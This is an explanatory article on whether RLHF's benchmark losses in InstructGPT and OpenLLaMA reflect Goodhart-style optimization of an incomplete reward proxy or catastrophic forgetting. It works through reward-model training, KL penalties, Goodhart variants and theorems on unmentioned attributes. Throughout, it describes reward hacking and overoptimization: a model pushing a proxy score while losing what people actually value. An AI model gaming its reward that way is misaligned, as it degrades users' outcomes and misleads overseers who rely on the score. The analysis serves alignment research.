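# Do RLHF benchmark regressions support Goodhart-style worries about optimizing proxies?

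## What RLHF optimizes and why abilities outside the reward might fall

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

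RLHF sometimes lowers scores on tests of other abilities, such as translating French, while raising the score for predicted preference. One explanation is that the reward leaves out things people value, and theory predicts that hard optimization of an incomplete target will damage what the target omits. The other is that training on any narrow set of data disturbs what a network learned earlier, whatever the target is.

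### From predicting text to pursuing a reward

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of internet text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The model learns facts, some arithmetic and some French along the way, because these help it predict text.

Pretraining does not teach the model to treat an instruction as something to carry out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example prompt. On the web, a line like that might appear in a list of writing exercises, so more exercises would be a reasonable continuation. Given a French request for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts instead of a story.

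Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. A contractor writes a good story about a wise frog, and the model trains to imitate it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The next step is training the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes four to nine frog stories, and a contractor ranks them. Nine ranked stories yield 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected story. The reward model is also a language model, altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training pushes the preferred story's number above the rejected one's, and the gap between them gives the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring story. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. These predictions are rough. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors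 outside their training group about 70% of the time.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new frog stories and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the choices that led to high scores more likely and the others less likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the reward model's score stood in for human judgment. The score is a proxy, meaning a measurable objective that a developer optimizes in place of what people want. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes even a nearly perfectly trained reward model as at best correlated with usefulness in practice. Developers have since added rewards that a program can verify, but they still train on learned preferences too.

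### How far the model has moved

PPO does not maximize the reward alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, InstructGPT's training maximized the average of

reward(x, y) − β · log [ p_new(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_SFT is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to it before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm, taken over answers from the model in training, is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

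Suppose only two frog stories were possible, A and B, and the starting model wrote each half the time. After training, the model writes A 90% of the time. The logarithm for A is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and for B it is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The divergence is the average of these, weighted by how often the trained model writes each story: 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. If training had changed nothing, it would be 0. Suppose instead that the starting model had written A only 1% of the time and training raised it to 50%. The divergence would then be about 1.61, more than four times as large, because training made a very rare answer common.

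Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which more proxy reward brings less of what the proxy stands for. But KL divergence does not directly measure how hard a reward has been pushed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a model raise the divergence without raising any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. The penalty is also calculated only on answers to the training prompts, so a small divergence on frog stories does not guarantee a small change on French news articles, which the same weights also handle.

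### What lies outside the reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Multiple-choice tests of common sense usually report accuracy, the share of correct choices. Reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP report F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Translation tests report BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. A score can therefore fall for reasons other than lost ability. For example, a model that has learned to add polite sentences around a correct answer will lose F1 points for the extra words.

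French-to-English translation is a clear example of an ability outside the reward. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. Contractors ranked stories, lists of ideas, summaries and chat replies, and open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts for the reward model. A reward model trained on such comparisons is almost never trained to score one translation above another. Reading comprehension is less far outside the reward, since about 3% of the prompts asked questions about a supplied text. How far an ability is outside the reward depends on how often people compared outputs that required it. The contractors might well have valued good translation even though they were rarely asked to rank it.

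An ability outside the reward does not necessarily decline. Lambert notes that training on preferences alone also improves mathematical reasoning and coding. But Ouyang and colleagues found declines on translation and reading comprehension, among other tests. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that both abilities declined during a training run as the reward rose. Common-sense scores in the same run rose and then fell.

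### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when longer frog stories are better up to a page and worse beyond it. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal.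 For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own aims, like the people in colonial India who are said to have bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The most important distinction for benchmark regressions is between measuring something badly and leaving it out. In a simple case of bad measurement, the proxy is a story's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues show that expected true quality then rises half as much as the proxy, so a story 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average in true quality. If the noise has three times the variance of true quality, the expected gain shrinks to 1 point. It never becomes a loss, so this kind of noise makes optimization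 less efficient, but more optimization still helps.

That conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error and confirms that normally distributed errors do little harm. But when very large errors are common enough (formally, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and selecting more strongly on the proxy makes the outcome worse.

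A reward can also omit something people care about, which is a different defect from scoring it inaccurately. Suppose people care about both frog stories and translation, and the reward model scores frog stories perfectly. Losing the ability to translate French would still not lower a model's score. Collecting more rankings of frog stories or training a larger reward model would reduce any error in the story scores, but neither would add translation to the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls such omissions unmentioned attributes and proves that optimization can reduce them without limit under certain conditions, mainly that the attributes compete for a scarce resource.

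Leaving an ability out of the reward does not by itself determine whether that ability improves or declines. If writing good stories and translating well draw on the same knowledge of language, rewarding stories could also improve translation. If the abilities are unrelated, translation should stay the same. A decline therefore needs some further cause, and the two explanations disagree about what that cause is.

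### Catastrophic forgetting

The rival explanation comes from research on much smaller networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces the problem to two papers, by McCloskey and Cohen and by Ratcliff, which found that learning new patterns could suddenly and completely erase old ones. McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 addition facts that involve the number one, then trained it on the 17 that involve two. Within five passes over the new facts, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After ten passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

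French locates the cause in the shared weights. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. New training adjusts them to suit the new examples without checking whether they still suit the old ones. Training on sums with two disrupted sums with one because both used the same weights, not because it penalized correct answers to the earlier sums.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for what follows RLHF, since InstructGPT could still write a story in French. Early research gave reasons to expect something milder in large models. McRae and Hetherington found that the interference disappeared in well-structured domains when a network had first trained on a broad random sample of the domain, and the internet text used in pretraining is a very broad sample of language. Other researchers found that a network that appeared to have lost its old associations could often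 relearn them very quickly, so a test score of zero did not always mean the associations were completely gone.

### One curve, two explanations

Researchers commonly call these losses an "alignment tax", but they use the term differently, which can hide their disagreement. Broadly, it means anything extra given up to make a system behave as intended. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time and computing power as well as lost performance, while *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reserves "performance taxes" for regressions against an unaligned baseline. Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment tax" for the performance loss itself. Lin and colleagues treat the tax as inherently a matter of catastrophic forgetting, so their usage assumes a cause of the loss.

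In older usage, "alignment tax" did not imply that a model had forgotten anything. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the tax from placing a long prompt of example conversations in front of a language model. With the prompt, small models did worse on language and coding tests, while large models did about as well as before. The prompt changed no weights, so the tax on the small models did not come from forgetting.

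The implications of a falling benchmark score depend on its cause. On the incomplete-proxy explanation, translation gets worse because the reward omits it and optimization favors what the reward includes. A stronger optimizer should then do more damage, and a lasting repair has to change the objective. The regressions would be a small, measurable case of the danger that people fear from much more capable systems pursuing incomplete goals. On the forgetting explanation, translation gets worse because training on a narrow set of prompts changed weights that translation needed. Training the model to imitate frog stories could do the same harm without any reward, and a better optimizer might do less harm if it reached the same reward with smaller changes to the model. The regressions would then reflect how neural networks store what they learn and provide little evidence about proxies.

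A single training run cannot establish why a translation score fell, because the reward, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the number of weight updates all increase as training continues. The fall correlates equally well with all three.

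## The regressions measured in InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA

Two studies supply most of the evidence in this dispute, both on models that developers have long since replaced. In 2022, OpenAI tested versions of InstructGPT with up to 175 billion weights. Lin and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, in a paper first released in 2023 and published in final form at a conference in November 2024. Both studies found losses in reading comprehension and translation, but measured them against different baselines.

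### InstructGPT's scores

Ouyang and colleagues ran the same public tests on four versions of the 175B model: GPT-3 itself, the SFT model, the PPO model and PPO-ptx, which adds pretraining text to PPO's reinforcement learning to reduce regressions. The name InstructGPT usually means PPO-ptx, but the dispute is mainly about PPO, because it shows what happens without the added pretraining text.

OpenAI ran most tests in two ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction and the question. In a few-shot test, the prompt starts with solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP used four extra passages with questions, and translation used 15 worked examples. On these three tests the models wrote their answers, and OpenAI kept only the text before the first line break. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gives the start of a scene and several ways it could continue, and OpenAI compared the probabilities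 the model gave to each continuation. RTE tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, and the only options are yes and no.

| Test (measure) | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
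| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| | few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | six examples | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

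PPO scored below GPT-3 on the first four tests with both kinds of prompt. In the zero-shot tests, it lost about a third of GPT-3's score on SQuADv2, more than a third on translation and about half on DROP. The loss on HellaSwag was much smaller, at 3.8 points. Zero-shot F1 also fell from 42.6 to 34.5 on QuAC, a test of questions asked in conversation about a paragraph.

Scores on other tests rose. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the share of answers that were both true and informative increased from 25% to 75%. Contractors had instructions to value truthful answers, so the reward clearly covered this ability.

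The gain on RTE is harder to attribute to the reward, since classification made up only 3.5% of the reward model's prompts. GPT-3 scored 56%, little better than guessing between yes and no, and PPO scored 70%. The test has only 277 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, but a 14-point rise is larger than chance would usually produce. Accuracy at labelling film reviews as positive or negative rose by 2 points from about 90%.

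Translation suffered and RTE did not, so RLHF does not damage everything that the reward omits or everything that the model learned earlier. Either explanation has to account for the difference between the two tasks.

### How much of the loss came before reinforcement learning

SFT uses no reward, so a loss already present in the SFT column is hard to attribute to optimizing a proxy. Subtracting the SFT score from GPT-3's gives a rough estimate of how much of each drop occurred before reinforcement learning.

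| Test | Prompt | Fall from GPT-3 to PPO | Fall from GPT-3 to SFT | Share already in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 20.6 | 6.6 | 32% |
| | few-shot | 17.8 | 3.9 | 22% |
| DROP | zero-shot | 14.5 | 11.7 | 81% |
| | few-shot | 7.5 | none (rose 0.6) | 0% |
| French to English | zero-shot | 14.8 | 2.0 | 14% |
| | few-shot | 13.4 | 4.9 | 36% |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 3.8 | 2.8 | 74% |
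| | few-shot | 3.2 | 5.0 | more than all |

With either kind of prompt, most of the loss on translation and SQuADv2 appears only after reinforcement learning. Anyone who attributes the regressions to forgetting alone has to explain why imitating human answers did so little harm to translation when reinforcement learning did so much.

On DROP, the stage of training at which the loss appears depends on whether the prompt includes examples. In the zero-shot test, DROP looks like the opposite case, with four fifths of the loss coming before any reinforcement learning. With four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3, and the entire 7.5-point loss came after SFT. The SFT model had evidently kept the ability to answer DROP questions but stopped showing it without examples. A reader could therefore cite the zero-shot scores as evidence for forgetting and the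 few-shot scores as evidence against it.

The subtraction is also only approximate, because PPO did not start from the SFT model in the table. That model made 16 passes over the contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues prepared a separate starting model for reinforcement learning, which made two passes and also trained on a 10% mix of pretraining text. The published table has no scores for it. Because of the fewer passes and the pretraining text, it had probably lost less performance than the SFT model. If so, reinforcement learning caused more of the loss than the subtraction suggests. In the extreme case, where the starting model still matched GPT-3 on zero-shot DROP, reinforcement learning would account for all 14.5 points instead of 2.7.

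OpenAI used the reward model to choose its final SFT model, so the SFT column also reflects a little selection for reward, although far less than the PPO column does. The fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass through the training data, but OpenAI kept training because the later versions scored better with the reward model and with contractors.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a later study, trained seven newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical material. The imitation stage, fine-tuning on example answers, caused the most deterioration. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, caused less and partly reversed the earlier losses. This resembles InstructGPT's zero-shot DROP scores but is the reverse of its translation scores. However,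 DPO is an imperfect stand-in for PPO because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new answers and pushing their scores up.

### The losses over a training run

InstructGPT's table compares finished models, whereas Lin and colleagues tracked the regressions during training. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B because its pretraining data is public, so they could test remedies that reuse it. They fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on prompts from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

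The main OpenLLaMA experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method than PPO. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scored them. The model was then trained to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and the next round began with the updated model. After ten rounds, it had written about 655,000 answers and trained on about 20,000 of them. The reward affects the model only by determining which answers it imitates. Otherwise, each update is the same kind of step as in SFT.

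The benchmarks fell into three groups. SQuAD and DROP tested reading comprehension, and the translation benchmark was again French to English. The common-sense group had three multiple-choice tests: ARC, on school science; PIQA, on how everyday objects work; and RACE, which uses passages from school exams and is arguably a reading test too.

Lin and colleagues measured each loss against the model after the ShareGPT stage, so their "alignment tax" leaves out any harm from that stage. Ouyang and colleagues measured theirs against GPT-3. InstructGPT's zero-shot tax would be smaller by Lin's method, falling from 14.5 points to 2.7 on DROP and from 20.6 to 14.0 on SQuADv2, with the caveat about PPO's starting model.

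As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense accuracy rose before it fell. Medical researchers call this kind of evidence a dose-response pattern, meaning that more of the treatment brings more of the effect. It strengthens the case that the preference-training stage itself causes the losses. It also counts against the idea that the losses are a one-time effect of turning the model into a chatbot, since OpenLLaMA had already learned to chat from ShareGPT and its performance kept declining over successive rounds.

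Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model for twice the usual time. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, even though they mixed pretraining text into the training.

Both explanations predict this pattern, because ten rounds involve more selection for reward and more training on a narrow set of prompts than two rounds do.

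The rise and fall in common-sense scores doesn't settle the question either. Under the incomplete-proxy explanation, clear, sensible answers could raise both reward and common-sense scores until optimization goes past the range where the two improve together, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart. Under the forgetting explanation, the early rounds could teach the model something useful about answering questions, with the accumulating disturbance later outweighing that benefit. The curve does rule out the simplest form of each explanation, since for a while the model gained reward and trained on narrow data without any drop in common-sense scores.

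### Losses that may come from the form of the answer

In the OpenLLaMA results, the two benchmark groups that fell throughout used a program to compare the model's wording with a reference, while the group that rose at first was multiple choice. RLHF changes how a model phrases its answers, and that alone can lower a word-matching score.

A small amount of extra wording is enough. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If an answer contains all r words of the reference and adds k others, then

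F1 = 2r / (2r + k)

One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly that scores 1, while one that writes "That would be people aged 25 to 44" scores 0.55 because of the five extra words, even though its answer shows the same understanding of the passage.

The same formula can roughly estimate how much padding would explain InstructGPT's losses. On zero-shot SQuADv2, PPO's score was 68% of GPT-3's. If both models found the same answers, GPT-3 added nothing to them, and PPO padded each one in proportion to its length, PPO would have needed about one extra word for every word of the reference answer to score that low. On DROP it would have needed about two. Those are modest amounts for a chatbot, so padding could in principle explain the whole loss on both tests.

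Translation is different because the answers are long. BLEU falls roughly in proportion to the share of filler in the text, and PPO's zero-shot score was 62% of GPT-3's. Filler alone would have had to make each translation about 60% longer to explain that gap. That is 12 extra words on a 20-word sentence, more than a brief introduction would add. But a more severe failure was possible because OpenAI cut answers at the first line break. If a model wrote an opening remark on its own line, the program would have discarded the translation and scored the remark.

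*'Tis but Thy Name* (2022) notes that F1 and exact match, which credits only answers identical to a reference, penalize longer and more detailed answers. It also argues that no F1 cutoff separates right answers from wrong ones well. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) finds that exact match gives lower scores than a judge of correctness does, because it rejects right answers that contain extra words. Neither study measures how much of an RLHF regression comes from these scoring problems.

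InstructGPT's own results offer some indirect evidence. Ouyang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and they suspected that contractors had rewarded it for expressing uncertainty. Contractors found that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers to tasks based on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This would be surprising if the model had become much worse at reading. Its improved RTE score also suggests that it had not, since that test requires a model to understand a passage but leaves it no freedom over wording.

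The few-shot scores are a better check. Solved examples show a model what form of answer the test expects, so they should repair a loss that comes only from format. On DROP, they turned the SFT model's loss of 11.7 points into a small gain and halved PPO's loss. They reduced PPO's loss only from 20.6 points to 17.8 on SQuADv2, and from 14.8 to 13.4 on translation. Format therefore seems to explain much of the loss on DROP but little of it on translation. The check is imperfect, because reinforcement learning on direct instructions may also have made PPO less likely to copy the form of the examples.

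Answer length cannot affect HellaSwag scores, because the model writes nothing. PPO still lost 3.8 points in the zero-shot test and 3.2 in the few-shot test, and with more than 10,000 questions, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either loss. HellaSwag is the best protected of the four tests against padding, and it also shows by far the smallest loss. A drop here need not mean weaker common sense, because the score depends on the probabilities that a model gives to particular sentences, and training on polished answers could change the style it expects.

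In a newer study that measured format directly, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Every test prompt asked for a specific final line, and they counted how often a model left it out. After supervised fine-tuning, 24% of answers lacked the line. Reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify cut that share to 2.5%, while training with random rewards made little difference. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve answer format as well as disturb it. They conclude that answer-format effects distort accuracy scores on benchmarks like theirs.

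The same study also gives reason for caution about small differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the data. The average score varied by 7.7 points. In the worst run, the model failed to produce the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 3% and 10% in the other two, so format was part of the problem there as well. Their models and tests were very different from OpenAI's, so the 7.7-point figure does not carry over directly. But InstructGPT's table gives only one score for each model and prompt, so gaps of 2 or 3 points, such as the SFT model's zero-shot losses on translation and HellaSwag, are weak evidence. The losses of 14 to 20 points after PPO are much harder to dismiss as chance.

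Format also does not explain all of the deterioration in newer models. Thede and colleagues score what a model can do under good prompting separately from whether it follows a required output format. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal material, its scores for factual knowledge and instruction-following rose slightly, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. Padding is unlikely to have caused that fall, because the measure was accuracy. The fall is in the same broad area as InstructGPT's weakness in translation.

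For InstructGPT, researchers could settle much of the question without training anything, because OpenAI released its models' answers on these tests. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) suggests using recall, which counts how many of the reference answer's words appear in a model's answer and ignores any others. Rescoring the SQuADv2 answers by recall would show how many of PPO's 20.6 missing points came from extra words around a correct answer.

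## The case that an incomplete reward drives the losses

The incomplete-proxy explanation rests on a mathematical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about machines that optimize only some of the things people value. They proved it for a general model of a person who delegates to a machine, using a social media feed as their worked example. Applying the result to InstructGPT also requires identifying a scarce resource that translation and pleasing answers compete for.

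### The model and its two theorems

The model describes the world as a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. More of any attribute is better. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses more of the resource. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The person can change the world only through a robot. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and never revises it. The robot then changes the world gradually. The only assumptions are that every state along the way respects the resource constraint and that the proxy eventually rises as far as the constraint allows.

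Under Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state was not final.

This does not make the final state bad, since the unmentioned attributes might matter little or their minimum might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It requires that for every level of utility, meaning the total value of the world to the person, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it does not stretch off to infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely explain this condition as saying that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When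 the condition holds, full optimization of any incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The proof uses the same exchange as before. Compactness guarantees that one of the states meeting the chosen level of utility has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy value by lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising one in the proxy. A robot that maximizes the proxy must therefore leave the set of acceptable states. The condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can optimize fully while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

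When the condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Each further gain in an attribute adds less utility or uses more of the resource, so exchanges that raise utility at first eventually lower it. If gaining a point of one attribute always meant losing exactly one equally valuable point of another, a robot could go on exchanging them forever without leaving anyone worse off.

### Four attributes and a budget of 100

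The feed in the example has four attributes: ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers put only A and B in the proxy. The minimum for every attribute is taken to be zero.

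Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to exactly 100, so no attribute can rise unless another falls. The robot raises A and B together and lowers C and D together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
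| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small gain in A lowers C by only a seventh as much, so utility rises. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and utility peaks at 20. By (7, 7, 1, 1) utility is back to its starting value of 16. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy removes the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being. The table also illustrates the proof of Theorem 2. No state with a utility of at least 16 has a proxy above 14, but the robot can reach 14.1, so full optimization must end below 16.

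Diversity and well-being fall from the first step, even while the feed as a whole improves. So a model can regress on a benchmark and still be better overall.

The harm in this example also has a limit, because no attribute can go below zero. Benchmark scores are limited too, because BLEU cannot go below 0 and guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above zero. Theorem 1 is therefore more relevant to them than Theorem 2, which concerns unlimited harm. Taken literally, Theorem 1 implies that an omitted ability ends at zero. InstructGPT's PPO model still scored 24.2 BLEU on zero-shot translation, but this is consistent with the theorem because OpenAI stopped training long before any such endpoint.

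If the feed instead starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), the squares add up to 36, so 64 of the 100 units are unused. The robot can raise A and B to 6.4 each without touching C or D, which lifts utility from 12 to 18.8. The constraint then binds, so raising any attribute further requires lowering another. If the robot continues, C and D go to zero and utility drops to 14.1, which is still better than the initial 12. The final state is the same as before, but much of the gain in A and B came without lowering the unmentioned attributes. Whether an omission does damage early in training therefore depends on how much slack there is at the start.

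### Older versions of the worry

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stated the general idea six years before the theorems appeared. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he described a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* presents this as part of a warning about highly capable AI that makes excellent decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal.

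*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that the claim is likely to hold when a system pushes its target to unusual values, but not obviously otherwise. An AI that has to raise a factory's output from 10 widgets to 15 can use better methods, whereas one that has to make as many widgets as possible would benefit from controlling everything. The post adds that even a modest target can be dangerous if the system also tries to eliminate every random variation around it. RLHF with a KL penalty is closer to the modest target, because the penalty discourages extreme changes.

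Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on work by Holmström and Milgrom about teachers. If a school pays teachers according to standardized test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can then be better than a bonus. In this example, the scarce resource is clearly the teachers' time.

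### The mapping onto RLHF

In the strongest version of the argument, the attributes are the abilities and qualities that people value in a language model, such as truthfulness, good stories, French translation and reading comprehension. The reward model is the proxy, and PPO corresponds to the robot that optimizes it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) notes that developers train the reward model, freeze it and then optimize against it, so the proxy is fixed, as the theorems require.

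GPT-3 would correspond to the feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), because pretraining had given it wide knowledge of languages and facts but little tendency to follow instructions. Optimizing the reward would then at first bring large gains in usefulness and small losses elsewhere. The losses would grow as the reward rose, as they did in OpenLLaMA.

Several of InstructGPT's results fit the view that an incomplete reward drives the losses. Contractors had instructions to reward truthful answers, and scores on TruthfulQA rose sharply. Translation got much worse, mostly after reinforcement learning began, and the contractors had almost never compared translations.

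RTE fits the explanation less well, because PPO's score rose even though the reward model's training included few classification tasks. In the feed example, a robot that wastes nothing never raises an unmentioned attribute, since it could use the same resource to raise the proxy. The explanation could still hold if the reward covers part of what RTE requires, such as answering the question asked. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test. If any ability that improves counts as covered and any that declines counts as omitted, no result could contradict it. Researchers have to classify each ability before seeing the scores, for instance by the share of comparisons that involved it.

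### What could be scarce

The proof of Theorem 1 needs a resource that worse translation would release and better stories could use.

Abilities might compete for the model's parameters, since a network has a fixed number of weights and knowledge of French, for example, takes up some of their capacity. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes a related argument about width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Across model sizes in five families of pretrained models, benchmark scores appeared to trade off against one another. After dividing the scores by width, the correlation became positive in every family, going from −0.99 to 0.96 in the Pythia family. The paper concludes that narrow models have too few channels for their abilities. This is weak evidence for a trade-off in RLHF, because dividing two scores by the same number can make them move together even when they are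 unrelated, and because the paper compares different pretrained models rather than one model before and after preference training.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes, for simplicity, that each correction to a model's behavior adds a burden to its capacity. But it describes the real alignment tax as spread across the network, partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning that alignment training can improve other abilities. Its experiments did not test whether corrections use up capability. The idea that RLHF exhausts the capacity of a model's weights is therefore still a hypothesis, and not an especially natural one for a 175-billion-parameter model that learned from 31,000 prompts.

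Probability is a better candidate in one respect, because it is strictly limited. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking in these terms, as a shift of probability toward outputs that maximize the proxy while performance on the true objective falls. But each prompt has its own total, so making a polite frog story more likely takes probability from other frog stories and not from translations of a French news article. Probability can explain a trade-off only between answers to the same prompt, such as a bare translation and one with a friendly introduction.

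The KL penalty looks like a budget too, since PPO pays for every departure from the starting model. For a single prompt, the best possible response to the penalty has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives from this how the average of any other measure m will change:

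change in m = Cov(m, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

Both the covariance and the average are computed over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with high m tend to have high reward, negative if they tend to have low reward, and zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a model asked to translate a sentence gives a bare translation half the time, which scores 40 BLEU, and a chatty one half the time, which scores 20, for an average of 30. If the reward model scores chatty answers high enough above bare ones to raise their share to 90%, the average falls to 22. If it gives both answers the same reward, the average stays at 30, however weak the KL penalty is. In this calculation, the harm comes from rewarding chattiness, which happens to conflict with BLEU, and leaving translation quality out of the reward does no harm by itself.

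*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that people's comparisons happened to favor, and shows that optimization amplifies both. In its two-answer example, RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive during training.

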